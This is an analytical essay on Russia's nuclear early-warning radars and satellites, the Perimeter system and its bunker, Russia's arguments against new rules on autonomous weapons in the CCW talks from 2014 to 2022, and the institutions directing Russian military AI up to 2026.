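Russia replaced the lost radars with a new type, the Voronezh, and put them all on its own territory. The Voronezh uses prefabricated modules, so it is quicker to build, and it needs fewer staff. Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) gives a reported range of 4,200 kilometres. The first, at Lekhtusi near St Petersburg, went on combat duty in February 2012. One at Armavir in the south followed in 2013, then four more in 2014 and three in December 2017.

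That makes nine, but CSIS's *Russia Adds 3 New Radars to Missile Early Warning System* (2017) counted seven. Some radars, such as the one in Kaliningrad, began with limited duty, so the two counts may differ only on when a radar is considered in service. In February 2017, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told parliament that Russia had closed the ring of radars along its borders for the first time in its post-Soviet history, according to Interfax's *Russia creates solid radar field along borders*.

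The 2026 *Early warning* page of the website Russian strategic nuclear forces lists eleven Voronezh radars as operational at eight sites, along with four of older types. The real number may be lower. Ukrainian drones attacked the Armavir site on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. Russia's current nuclear policy treats such an attack as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. According to the website's August 2026 update, it is unclear whether the Armavir radars are working again, or whether a reported attack on the Orsk radar on 26 May 2024 did any damage. It is also unclear whether the old radar at Olenegorsk, where a Voronezh has been under construction for about ten years, is still running.

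The satellites have done worse. Russia announced the new system, EKS, in 1999 and signed the contract in March 2002, but did not launch the first satellite until November 2015, by which time the old ones had failed. *Kommersant*, which Ryabikhin cites, reported that at the end of 2014 only two were still working properly, for a few hours a day. Podvig's estimates cover the periods before and after.

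| Date of estimate | Warning satellites working |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | 2 |
| November 2013 | 3 |
| February 2015 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 4 |
| March 2025 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 1 |
| January 2026 | possibly 4 |

For at least nine months in 2015, Russia had no warning satellites. Ryabikhin plays this down, writing that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radar does. That is hard to reconcile with Danilevich's recollection that satellites added 20 minutes or more. Launch on warning would still have been possible in theory, because in the Soviet timetable the leaders' ten minutes started when radar confirmed the attack, and Russia still had the radars. But it had lost the earlier alert and, more seriously, the ability to check radar warnings against a second kind of sensor.

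Four EKS satellites are probably enough to continuously cover the areas from which missiles might come. Russia launched its fourth in May 2020, so the gaps in coverage lasted more than five years. Reliable detection would probably take the full set of ten, of which Russia has launched six.

The last two rows of the table need explaining. In late December 2025, *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (NV, 2025) and other news reports carried Podvig's finding that only one satellite was left. He had looked for the regular orbit corrections that the old satellites needed in order to detect missiles against the background of space. The new ones can apparently look straight down at the Earth and tolerate more drift. Other satellite watchers pointed out that the four newest satellites had stayed roughly in position, and one watcher, Scott Tilley, had picked up radio activity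 consistent with normal operation. On 1 January 2026, Podvig conceded on the website *Russian strategic nuclear forces* that he might have "jumped the gun", though he still thought the orbits looked unhealthy.

### Briefcases, computers and a mountain

Russia still has three nuclear briefcases. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) names the holders as President Vladimir Putin, defence minister Andrei Belousov and chief of the General Staff Valery Gerasimov, and says that Belousov or Gerasimov must co-sign any order from Putin. Chatham House, however, found that scholars disagree about whether one briefcase would be enough, and that Russian law gives the president the final say.

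The equipment behind the briefcases has changed more than the briefcases themselves. On 1 December 2014 a new National Defence Command and Control Centre took over from the General Staff's old headquarters, with a separate centre for nuclear forces. The Rocket Forces adopted a fourth generation of computerised command equipment along with the Yars missile. Ryabikhin writes that the first parts of a fifth generation were due after 2016. This equipment would carry an order directly to each launcher and could give newer missiles their targets in flight.

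A shorter chain saves time, but it may also leave fewer people who can spot a mistake. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) retells a story from a book by Yarynich, in which the Rocket Forces' command centre mistakenly sent out a preliminary command, the step that opens the way for a launch order. One missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others realised that the command was an error.

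On 11 November 2020 Putin told military and defence industry officials that Russia had almost finished an "absolutely secure facility" that could control its nuclear forces even after a nuclear strike. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) reported the speech and added a paragraph about Perimeter, which Putin did not mention in the quoted remarks.

Putin was probably talking about Object 1335, a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, found a poster with the history of the military unit that runs the bunker, and Podvig published a translation. In the late 1970s designers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection. They chose this mountain in 1981, partly because radio signals pass unusually well through its rock, and construction began in 1982 on the bunker, planned as a reserve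 central command post for the Rocket Forces. The poster's wording is close to Putin's, and the bunker was undergoing a large upgrade when he spoke. But he gave no name or location, so the link is an inference.

### Is Perimeter still in service?

The best evidence that Russia kept Perimeter is still a 2011 statement by Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system existed and was on combat duty. He was speaking on the record about a system under his own command, but he also had an interest in making Russia's enemies believe the claim.

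Later remarks provide less information about the system. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which at least assumed that the system worked. The former president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, but he was making a threat and gave no information about the hardware.

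In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used millions of Russian military procurement documents to trace large deliveries of building materials to Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024. The *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published their own stories about the same mountain. Outside analysts estimate that Russia also has three Sirena-M missiles, deployed since 2022, which carry a command module instead of warheads. Together with Karakaev's statement, this evidence makes it very likely that Russia still has a working system of this kind and is spending money on it.

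The word "reactivated" implies that Russia had switched Perimeter off. Claims that it did so in the 1990s have circulated without a named official or a document to support them. Podvig replied that nobody can reactivate something that "has never been deactivated". In his view, the poster leaves no doubt that the bunker stayed in operation. But the poster can't show that the command rockets did too, and Karakaev's statement doesn't rule out a lapse some fifteen years earlier, when money was short. Part of the confusion may arise because Perimeter is designed to be "switched off" outside a crisis.

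The story also shows how one finding can look like several. The day after Danwatch published, the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Marina Yesina's article (2026) summarised Danwatch and quoted two Western academics, but because it ran in a state newspaper, it could pass for official confirmation. The business news site BFM.ru (2026) was more careful, noting that the *Times* itself admitted that the exact purpose of parts of the site was impossible to confirm, and that the Russian academician Arbatov considered the foreign reports mostly conjecture. Kristensen and colleagues warn about similar repetition in their own field, where reports cite each other's estimates until they form an "echo chamber".

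Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the bunker's upgrade after 2005, wrote that the system can now run "both in automated and in automatic mode". If he meant the words strictly, the equipment can send a launch order without the duty crew. Yarynich had written in 2003 that it had no such capability. Podvig agrees with Khalin and thinks the option already existed in the 1980s, but he also cites a Soviet document showing that the military did not use it then. According to the document, a proposal to allow automatic operation only during crises was getting too little attention. No similar document shows which mode Russia uses today.

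### The claim that AI runs Perimeter

An automatic mode doesn't require artificial intelligence, since a simple circuit can apply fixed rules. There is very little evidence for the claim that AI software forms the core of Perimeter, which Ryabikhin passed on as unconfirmed. His footnote cites a single article on a Russian military website, and he names no official, programme or contract. In a comment under the essay, a reader who had worked with Yarynich objected, quoting Yarynich's statement that the bunker's crew must take part in preparing any launch order. Yarynich's book came out before the upgrade, so it can't rule out a later change. But the deliveries that Danwatch traced were building materials, and Khalin's remark is about who or what turns the key, so neither shows that the upgrade added AI.

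Podvig doubts that this last step matters much. An officer deep in a mountain who turns a key because a red light has come on is doing roughly what a wire could do. He worries more that people may act just as automatically at the start of the process, when they assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

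## 2014 to 2022: Russia's case against new rules on autonomous weapons

Podvig's doubt about the officer who turns a key because a red light has come on also applies to conventional weapons. If a machine finds and attacks a target hours after a person switched it on, it is unclear whether that person decided on the attack. Diplomats first discussed this question under the CCW at an informal meeting in Geneva in May 2014, followed by further informal meetings in 2015 and 2016. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, a chapter from a Russian research institute, reports that many European, African and Asian states and most of Latin America feared that machines without empathy would violate human dignity and that nobody would be accountable for what the machines did.

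By August 2016, some 30 states wanted to turn the talks into a formal Group of Governmental Experts. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of organisations that want a treaty, Russia was the only state to hint that it might block this. It didn't, and the parties created the group that December.

The group first met in November 2017. Ray Acheson, who follows the talks for a women's peace organisation, reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that most states considered a legally binding agreement the best option. Russia had submitted a paper opposing such an agreement a few days earlier. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) reported that Russia would not adhere to any ban, moratorium or regulation, although the passages it quotes are milder and are mainly objections to restricting weapons in advance. Russia submitted further papers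 in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. Its arguments hardly changed, though some are now much less convincing than others.

### Is existing law enough?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them out of proportion to the military gain, and it requires commanders to take precautions. Nobody in Geneva seriously disputed that these duties cover autonomous weapons, but Russia held that states need no new rules. In its March 2019 working paper, *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it argued that the existing rules "do not need to be modernized or adapted", because the person who plans an operation still decides whether and how to use the weapon.

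Russia relied on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to check new weapons. This article of the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Russia said that it examined prototypes at every stage of development, and again in service. It opposed a compulsory international procedure for these reviews and proposed that more states join the protocol and withdraw their reservations. The United States, India and Israel have never joined, so they would have had to do more than Russia to follow the proposal.

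Russia's July 2022 paper added some detail about its own practice, citing its armed forces' 2001 manual on humanitarian law, legal training for soldiers and legal advice for commanders. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares the paper with nine other proposals. The prohibitions in Russia's paper cover only the use of weapons, whereas a draft protocol from Argentina and seven other states would also have banned developing, producing, possessing and transferring the worst kinds.

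Chile and Mexico gave the best reply in August 2021, when they proposed elements of a treaty. They accepted that existing law applies, but argued that it was written on the assumption that a person would make value judgements at the moment of attack. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon at noon to search a valley for armoured vehicles until dusk. At five o'clock it finds one parked beside a bus full of civilians. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander couldn't have known about the bus at noon, and nobody is watching when the weapon finds it, so no person makes that judgement.

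Russia could answer that existing law already forbids launching a weapon whose effects the commander can't foresee. That rule covers extreme cases, but it doesn't specify whether the search may last ten minutes or six hours, or whether the valley may contain a village. National reviews don't settle this either, since each state applies its own standard. A group of 23 states and other parties, including Austria, Mexico and the Philippines, considered such reviews useful but insufficient.

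Other states also opposed new law. Vincent Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* groups Russia's 2022 paper with a British one and an American-led one, because all three treated existing law as sufficient. But Britain wanted a detailed manual on how to apply the law, and the American-led group offered a list of good practices. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) called it premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. That position is harder to defend than opposition to a treaty, because if existing law is sufficient, explaining how it applies should be fairly harmless.

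Russia also argued in 2021 that "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" couldn't by themselves justify restricting a weapon. The two phrases go back to the Martens clause, which the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens introduced at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can forbid on its own, so Russia's reading is defensible. But that reading doesn't prevent states from taking ethics into account when they write a new treaty.

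### Weapons that do not exist yet

In 2017 Russia called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the debate. In its 2018 paper, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and insisted that states agree on a definition before going further. The definition would have to describe the types of weapon and how states would produce, test and use them. It would also have to allow for future technology and make sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Describing how the weapons would be tested would be hard if, as Russia claimed, nobody had built any.

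States can also ban a weapon before armies use it. The parties to the CCW did this with blinding lasers in 1995, and China cited that protocol in 2022 as a model for banning some autonomous weapons. In its 2017 paper, Russia objected that autonomous weapons are a "far more complex and wide class of weapons", which people understand only roughly. This is a fair objection to a ban on the whole class, but a weaker one to a narrow ban, such as a ban on weapons that nobody can switch off.

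Russia used two very different definitions of an autonomous weapons system. In the 2018 paper it quoted a Defence Ministry definition that covers unmanned equipment working under remote control, by itself, or in some combination of the two. By that definition, an ordinary remote-controlled robot is an autonomous weapons system. A year later Russia proposed that the group discuss only unmanned equipment that carries out its missions "without any involvement of the operator". The proposal excluded munitions, existing highly automated systems and all unmanned aircraft. Russia repeated this narrower definition in 2022.

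| Who proposed it | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Does it cover a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Defence Ministry, quoted in 2018 | Unmanned equipment under remote control, autonomous or both; no munitions | Yes, unless the drone is itself a munition |
| Russia's diplomats, 2019 and 2022 | Unmanned equipment with no operator involvement; no munitions, drones or existing automated systems | No |
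| China, 2022 (weapons to ban) | A lethal weapon that has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond expectations | Only if it has every one of these features |
| Chile, Mexico and other states that want a treaty | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without direct human intervention | Yes |

Most states that want a treaty define autonomous weapons by what they do, which is to select and attack targets. Russia explained in 2018 that it rejected this approach because "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". This comes close to conceding that the weapons these states worry about already exist, in which case Russia's objection is to regulating them.

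Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, made a similar criticism in 2017, telling Defense One that Russian firms seemed to be racing to develop weapons that Russia's diplomats said didn't exist. The arms maker Kalashnikov was already advertising automatic targeting and firing, though advertising is weak evidence that a product works. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics, thought the Russians were also genuinely unsure how such systems would perform in battle. Russia was not solely to blame for the lack of an agreed definition. Several people who attended the 2017 meeting blamed its chairman, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, for steering the discussion towards AI in general when delegations had come prepared to discuss definitions.

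The spread of autonomous functions in the war in Ukraine has weakened this argument more than any of the others. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, describes how Russian drones use machine vision to navigate and recognise targets. He says human commanders still make the final decision to attack, so these drones don't show that anyone has fielded a weapon that needs no operator. But the functions that other states wanted to discuss are now in use. Russia can still maintain that fully autonomous weapons don't exist, mainly because its definition excludes drones and munitions, where the technology is spreading.

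### Who decides what counts as human control?

Russia never argued against human control itself. In 2019 it called control "an important limiting factor" and wanted every autonomous weapon to allow for intervention, including a complete shutdown. But it said the intervention could come from a human operator or from an "upper-level control system", without saying that this system had to include a person. In 2021 it said that direct operation is not the only way to keep effective control over a machine. It insisted that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

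Many states that want a treaty use the phrase "meaningful human control". Russia objected that the phrase has no basis in law and that states would use it for political ends. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could find criteria for how much control is enough. Setting such criteria is difficult, and even supporters of the phrase accept that the right amount of control depends on the situation. A person guarding a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a commander in a city has more time and many more people to protect.

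But humanitarian law contains many terms that need judgement. Russia accepts the rule against "excessive" harm to civilians, although armies have no formula for when harm becomes excessive. In 2021 it also proposed that autonomous weapons meet "criteria of adequacy and proportionality", which are hardly more precise than meaningful control. Vagueness alone is therefore a poor reason to leave the matter to each government.

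The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of humanitarian law, considers the loss of human control over the use of force its main concern about these weapons. It asked the CCW's parties to agree on what human control consists of. Chile and Mexico said an operator should know where and for how long the weapon will operate, understand the situation, be certain that the weapon identifies targets reliably, supervise it constantly and be able to shut it down. The two countries warned that separate national measures would produce no common standard.

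Constant supervision would rule out some weapons that armies want, such as one that keeps searching for targets after an enemy jams its radio link. France, Germany and five other European states therefore asked in 2022 for the ability to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible", an exception that covers many of the difficult cases.

Russia's position was closer in substance to the other side's than its tone suggested. Its 2021 paper accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make it more predictable and help it comply with the law. A group of 23 states and parties, including Austria and Mexico, proposed very similar limits in April 2022. In the example of the valley, a careful commander following either text might let the weapon search for less time and over a smaller area. But Russia would let each government decide whether to set such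 limits at all, while a common rule would be meant for the governments least inclined to set them.

### Would autonomy make attacks more accurate?

Russia has consistently argued that machines could protect civilians better than people do, because machines don't get tired or frightened and better guidance puts more weapons on military targets. In its 2018 paper, for example, Russia compared guided and unguided bombs aimed at the same target. The United States has made a similar case, and it deserves to be taken seriously, because an exhausted soldier who has just lost a friend may well be more dangerous to bystanders than a well-tested program.

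The bomb example supports only part of the claim, though. Guidance makes a bomb better at hitting a target that a person has already chosen. An autonomous weapon also has to recognise the target, which may mean telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a soldier who is attacking from one who is trying to surrender. If it does this badly, it can hit the wrong person even when its aim is accurate. The ICRC argues that the particular characteristics of autonomous weapons increase the risks for civilians.

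It is also odd that Russia lists the operator's "ethical, religious or moral stance" as a human weakness, along with error and stress. Russia may have meant prejudices that lead soldiers to kill civilians, but a machine without those prejudices would also lack the moral scruples that lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

Mako tests the accuracy argument against the war in Ukraine and concludes that Russian drones have worsened compliance with humanitarian law. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 percent rise in casualties from 2024. UN and Human Rights Watch investigators found that Russian operators had deliberately attacked civilians.

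The totals could have risen simply because armies flew more drones, and people were piloting many of them, so the figures don't prove that autonomy makes attacks less accurate. Some newer models trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator keep control even when the enemy jams radio signals. An operator can also use that control to hit a civilian deliberately. The war has weakened the argument that more accurate weapons make civilians safer, because this is true only if the people using the weapons want to spare civilians. This is also a problem for supporters of meaningful human control, since a person was in control and the attacks were still unlawful.

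### What Russia accepted in 2019

The group of experts did agree on something. It affirmed a set of guiding principles in 2018 and, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, added one on the interaction between people and machines in 2019. The CCW's parties, Russia included, adopted all eleven that November, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records. In shortened form they are:

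1. Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. Interaction between people and machines can take various forms at various stages, but should ensure that any use is lawful.
4. States must ensure accountability, including by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
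5. States must determine whether a new weapon would break international law.
6. States should consider security against hacking and theft, and the risk that the weapons spread or reach terrorists.
7. States should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
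10. Policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

Russia accepted human responsibility in the second and fourth principles, and it has not withdrawn that acceptance. It had made a similar argument in 2018, writing that an autonomous system can't perform its functions "without a human behind it". In 2021 it placed responsibility for using a weapon on the official who assigns the task and gives the order. It also held states, developers and producers responsible for decisions throughout the weapon's life. This position would be fairly strict if Russia applied it seriously.

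But a commander can be responsible for an attack without controlling it. The commander in the valley would have to answer for the bus under these principles, even if nobody could have stopped the weapon at five o'clock. The principles don't require a person to approve each target, or even to watch. The third comes closest to a rule on control, but it doesn't specify what form the control should take or when it should be exercised. That suited Russia's view that each state should choose.

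The principles also did not commit anyone to a treaty. They have no legal force, and the group affirmed them without prejudice to the outcome of later discussions. States that wanted a treaty could treat them as a first step, while Russia could treat the work as almost finished. Russia also got much of what it wanted, since the eighth, tenth and eleventh principles match its own arguments about accuracy, peaceful technology and the proper forum.

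Richard Moyes (2019), of the British campaign group Article 36, criticized even the first principle. He pointed out that no state had argued that humanitarian law didn't apply, so repeating that it did added nothing. He thought the wording narrowed the debate because it left out human rights law, which also applies outside armed conflict. Moyes was right that the principles settled little. They did give other states a text to hold Russia to, but Russia was comfortable with that text and opposed building on it.

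### The only proper forum

Finally, Russia argued that the discussion should stay in the CCW. It praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defense interests", and in 2021 it called moving the subject to another forum "counterproductive". It repeated the point in its 2024 submission to the UN. In the eleventh guiding principle, the CCW is described only as "an appropriate framework", which doesn't rule out others.

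The practical argument for negotiating in the CCW is that the main military powers belong to it and have to agree to its rules. Campaigners could answer by citing landmines and cluster munitions. When the CCW failed to ban these weapons, willing governments negotiated their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. Most of the world's governments joined these treaties, but the biggest military powers, Russia, China and the United States, joined neither, so both sides can cite the treaties in support of their case.

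The strength of Russia's argument depends partly on whether the CCW can reach decisions, and in 2021 and 2022 Russia did a lot to prevent them. During 2021 the group of experts tried to agree on a substantive report for the Review Conference in December. It failed, and Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The chairman, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had to issue the text as a summary under his own name.

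The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 with little to build on. Many delegations had hoped for a new political commitment on autonomous weapons, but the parties only renewed the group's mandate with small changes and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. The mandate allowed the group to consider "possible measures" but did not require it to negotiate a treaty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus. They didn't name Russia, but Boulanin makes clear that they were referring to Russia.

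The next session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia asked the group to postpone the meeting, arguing among other things that Western sanctions discriminated against it because some of its experts couldn't fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. The group needed consensus to adopt its agenda, and Russia objected. *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Russia refused to let the group meet in formal mode.

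The dispute used up two of the five days. Then the new chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, turned the session into an informal meeting, where the usual rules of procedure didn't apply. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* records that delegations spent Wednesday to Friday discussing written proposals. Russia said little except to answer remarks about Ukraine.

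Russia's complaint about flights may have been genuine, since many European countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. But travel problems don't explain its conduct in July, when a full Russian delegation attended. Boulanin reports that the delegation kept raising points of procedure, often about whether civil society organisations could take part, which left much less time for the proposals. Cuba and India sometimes supported Russia, while most others disagreed.

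By then the other states had moved closer together. Most favoured a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. The ICRC had recommended a version of this, and *Power of humanity* (2022), a document from the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, described growing support for it. *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, claimed that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations. This overstates the agreement, because the British and American-led papers relied on voluntary measures. But the United States, unlike Russia, acknowledged that its proposal was compatible with the two-tier approach.

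The group adopted a report in July only after removing nearly all the language about limits and human control. This left a recommendation to "intensify" consideration of the proposals in 2023, and the parties renewed the group's mandate on those terms in November. Stop Killer Robots declared that the CCW had failed. Some states also began to doubt whether it was the right place for the talks, which nevertheless continued there into 2026.

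## 2018 to 2026: the institutions that direct Russian military AI

While Russian diplomats in Geneva were calling the debate on autonomous weapons too speculative, the Defence Ministry was planning to put AI into Russian weapons. In 2018 it brought civilian ministries, the Russian Academy of Sciences and industry together at a conference that produced ten recommendations. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), by the Norwegian defence scholar Katarzyna Zysk, lists eight of them, none of which deals with human control. They include a research consortium, a national AI centre, a state system for training specialists, an AI laboratory at a military technology park, and war games to study how AI would change military operations. Officials later carried out several of these.

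### Who sets policy

Putin signed Russia's first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, as part of Decree 490. Sberbank, the country's largest state-owned bank, had a big part in drafting it, having become one of Russia's main AI developers under its chief executive, German Gref. The strategy runs to 2030 and is mostly about the civilian economy, though Zysk notes that it also covers recruiting talent for the military and the security services. It states that Russia is behind the United States and China.

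The 2024 revision responded to the arrival of chatbots. GZERO Media reported that Putin had promised a much more ambitious strategy, with money for supercomputers and a focus on generative AI, to prevent a Western monopoly. On 26 November 2026 he proposed another update because AI had reached a new level of independence. *Kommersant* gives the strategy's end date as 2036, which is probably the end date of the next version.

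Russia has changed its AI committees more often than its AI strategy. In May 2022 the government abolished its subcommittee on AI, which had been created in 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission. Its members include defence minister Andrei Belousov, Alexander Bortnikov of the FSB security service, Gref, and a former executive of the internet company Yandex, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The commission coordinates government work on AI and analyses "key risks and threats". In March the prime minister approved the members of a new government subcommittee. *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026), a note by the law firm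 KKMP, describes the result as a three-tier system that extends to the regions.

Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, headed the subcommittee and co-chaired the commission with Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. They chaired the commission's second meeting on 15 July, according to the President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). On 26 November Putin replaced Grigorenko on the commission with another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, the state broadcaster Vesti reported.

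The defence minister sits on this commission, but decisions about weapons more likely come from his ministry and the Security Council. Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) quotes the decree's statement of purpose, which mentions the economy, the social sphere and public administration but not defence. The commission's members also include a banker and the finance minister. In December 2025 Putin met the permanent members of the Security Council, his inner circle on security matters, to discuss further measures to develop AI for national security and defence. According to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025), he addressed the item to Defence Minister Belousov.

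### Who pays, builds and tests

By 2021 the ministry had built a network of research organisations (Chatham House, 2021). These organisations matter most for AI.

| Body | Set up | Task | Known output | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Foundation | 2012 | Pay for risky new technology with military and civilian uses | Marker ground robot, Udar unmanned tank project | Budget cuts up to 2018 |
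| Main Directorate of Innovative Development | February 2013 | Coordinate the ministry's research and watch foreign technology | More than 500 projects supported by September 2022 (official figure) | Renamed; formerly a directorate for research and advanced technologies |
| National Defence Management Centre | 2014 | Joint command of the armed forces | Reported use of AI to sort and analyse information | None known |
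| ERA technology park | Decree 364, 25 June 2018 | Research, training and prototypes | AI laboratory, workshop for small batches | New tax breaks from 2025 |
| AI department of the Defence Ministry | Announced August 2022 | Find AI technology for weapons | Plan for a database of useful technologies | None known |

The Advanced Research Foundation has a much smaller budget than DARPA, the Pentagon agency for experimental technology to which it is often compared. The foundation had 3.8 billion roubles in 2013, or about €90 million. Officials planned to raise this to 4.5 billion in 2015 and 2016 but cut it instead, and by 2018 it had fallen to 3.4 billion. DARPA received about €3.6 billion in 2022, some forty times the foundation's 2013 budget.

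The ministry brings soldiers, scientists and companies together at ERA. ERA opened its AI laboratory in September 2019, as the conference had recommended. Its workshops print parts in metal, plastic and ceramics and build prototypes. One of its projects is a search-and-rescue drone that is also supposed to recognise people who "pose a threat to society". It is hard to find out how much of this work has reached the army. The tax news site VATupdate (2024) reported that a new law exempted ERA's participants from value-added tax for ten years from January 2025, so ERA was probably still active at the end of 2024.

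Zysk dates the ministry's AI department to 2021, but C4ISRNET (2022), an American defence publication, reported that Alexander Osadchuk, who ran the innovation directorate, announced it at an arms fair on 17 August 2022. The ministry may have announced the plan in 2021 and opened the department a year later. The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, was to keep a database of AI technologies and recommend the best to the defence industry, and ERA was to test the projects that passed.

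Most of what the public knows about the department's work comes from Yelistratov himself. He told TASS (2022), a state news agency, that soldiers in Ukraine were sending back information that helped to make weapons "more efficient and smarter". He also told TASS that all weapons contained AI, especially high-precision ones. Yelistratov was an official whose job was to promote the technology, and his claim depends on a broad definition of AI. Zysk mentions Russian accounts in which even the Granit, a Soviet anti-ship missile, has AI algorithms. Under a definition that includes the Granit, the claim may be true, but it reveals little about machine learning.

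The state conglomerate Rostec builds much of the hardware. Its subsidiaries include the arms maker Kalashnikov and the electronics group Ruselectronics. Zysk lists smart munitions, unmanned vehicles and face recognition among the defence industry's AI projects. The Zhukovsky research centre, which grew out of state aviation institutes, developed Platform-GNS, a program for training neural networks to recognise objects. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, defence companies and military schools get the program free, and ERA uses it. The study is based on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels.

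Russia's best language models belong to civilian companies. In November 2019 Sberbank, Yandex, Gazprom Neft and others formed an alliance to develop AI for education, research and business. CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big technology companies and the Defence Ministry. Undisclosed partnerships are possible, but CSIS thinks individual engineers are more likely to adapt the companies' models informally.

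The ministry's own institutes are badly suited to this work. According to CSIS, they are good at missiles and electronic warfare but lack people who can write modern software. Before designing a new command system, they send its users paper questionnaires about what they need, and the answers often arrive late or incomplete. This helps explain why volunteers and civilian engineers wrote much of the software that Russian units use in Ukraine.

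The ministry has claimed links with more than 1,200 organisations in 25 regions, and its media group, Zvezda, counted over 150 working on AI for weapons and combat in 2022. These official figures indicate the network's size but don't show how many working products it has produced.

### The 2022 concept that outsiders can't read

In July 2022 Russia adopted a document that, going by its title, covers how the armed forces should develop and use weapons systems that contain AI. It ought to answer many of the questions raised in Geneva, but Zysk concluded that it "appears to be classified", and her source for its existence is a Russian diplomat's speech at the UN. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia gave the document's title and year in one sentence and quoted nothing from it.

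So the concept's requirements on human control, responsibility and legal review are not publicly known. The submission sets out Russia's position on all three, and the concept may well agree with it, but a statement written for other governments could be softer or stricter than an internal military document.

The submission lists eight methods of control. Some would restrict an attack directly, such as the limits on targets, time and area that Russia had already accepted in 2021. Others, such as factory quality control and supervision of how parts are scrapped, have little to do with whether a person controls an attack. The list begins with "increased reliability", although Russia later objects to "reliability" as one of several Western concepts that it says have no relation to law.

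Russia's separate list of ways to reduce risk includes "continuous operator monitoring" and an emergency stop at the operator's command. Chile and Mexico had asked for almost the same measures in their treaty proposal, but they wanted to make them compulsory, while Russia presents them as optional.

The submission repeats Russia's 2021 position that the official who orders the weapon's use must answer for it, and adds that this official should have "adequate knowledge and skills" about how the system works. Russia states that its legislation "fully provides for" the 2019 guiding principles, one of which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but it doesn't describe how its officials would check a weapon that uses machine learning. Russia's 2021 code of ethics for AI is voluntary and applies only to civilian uses.

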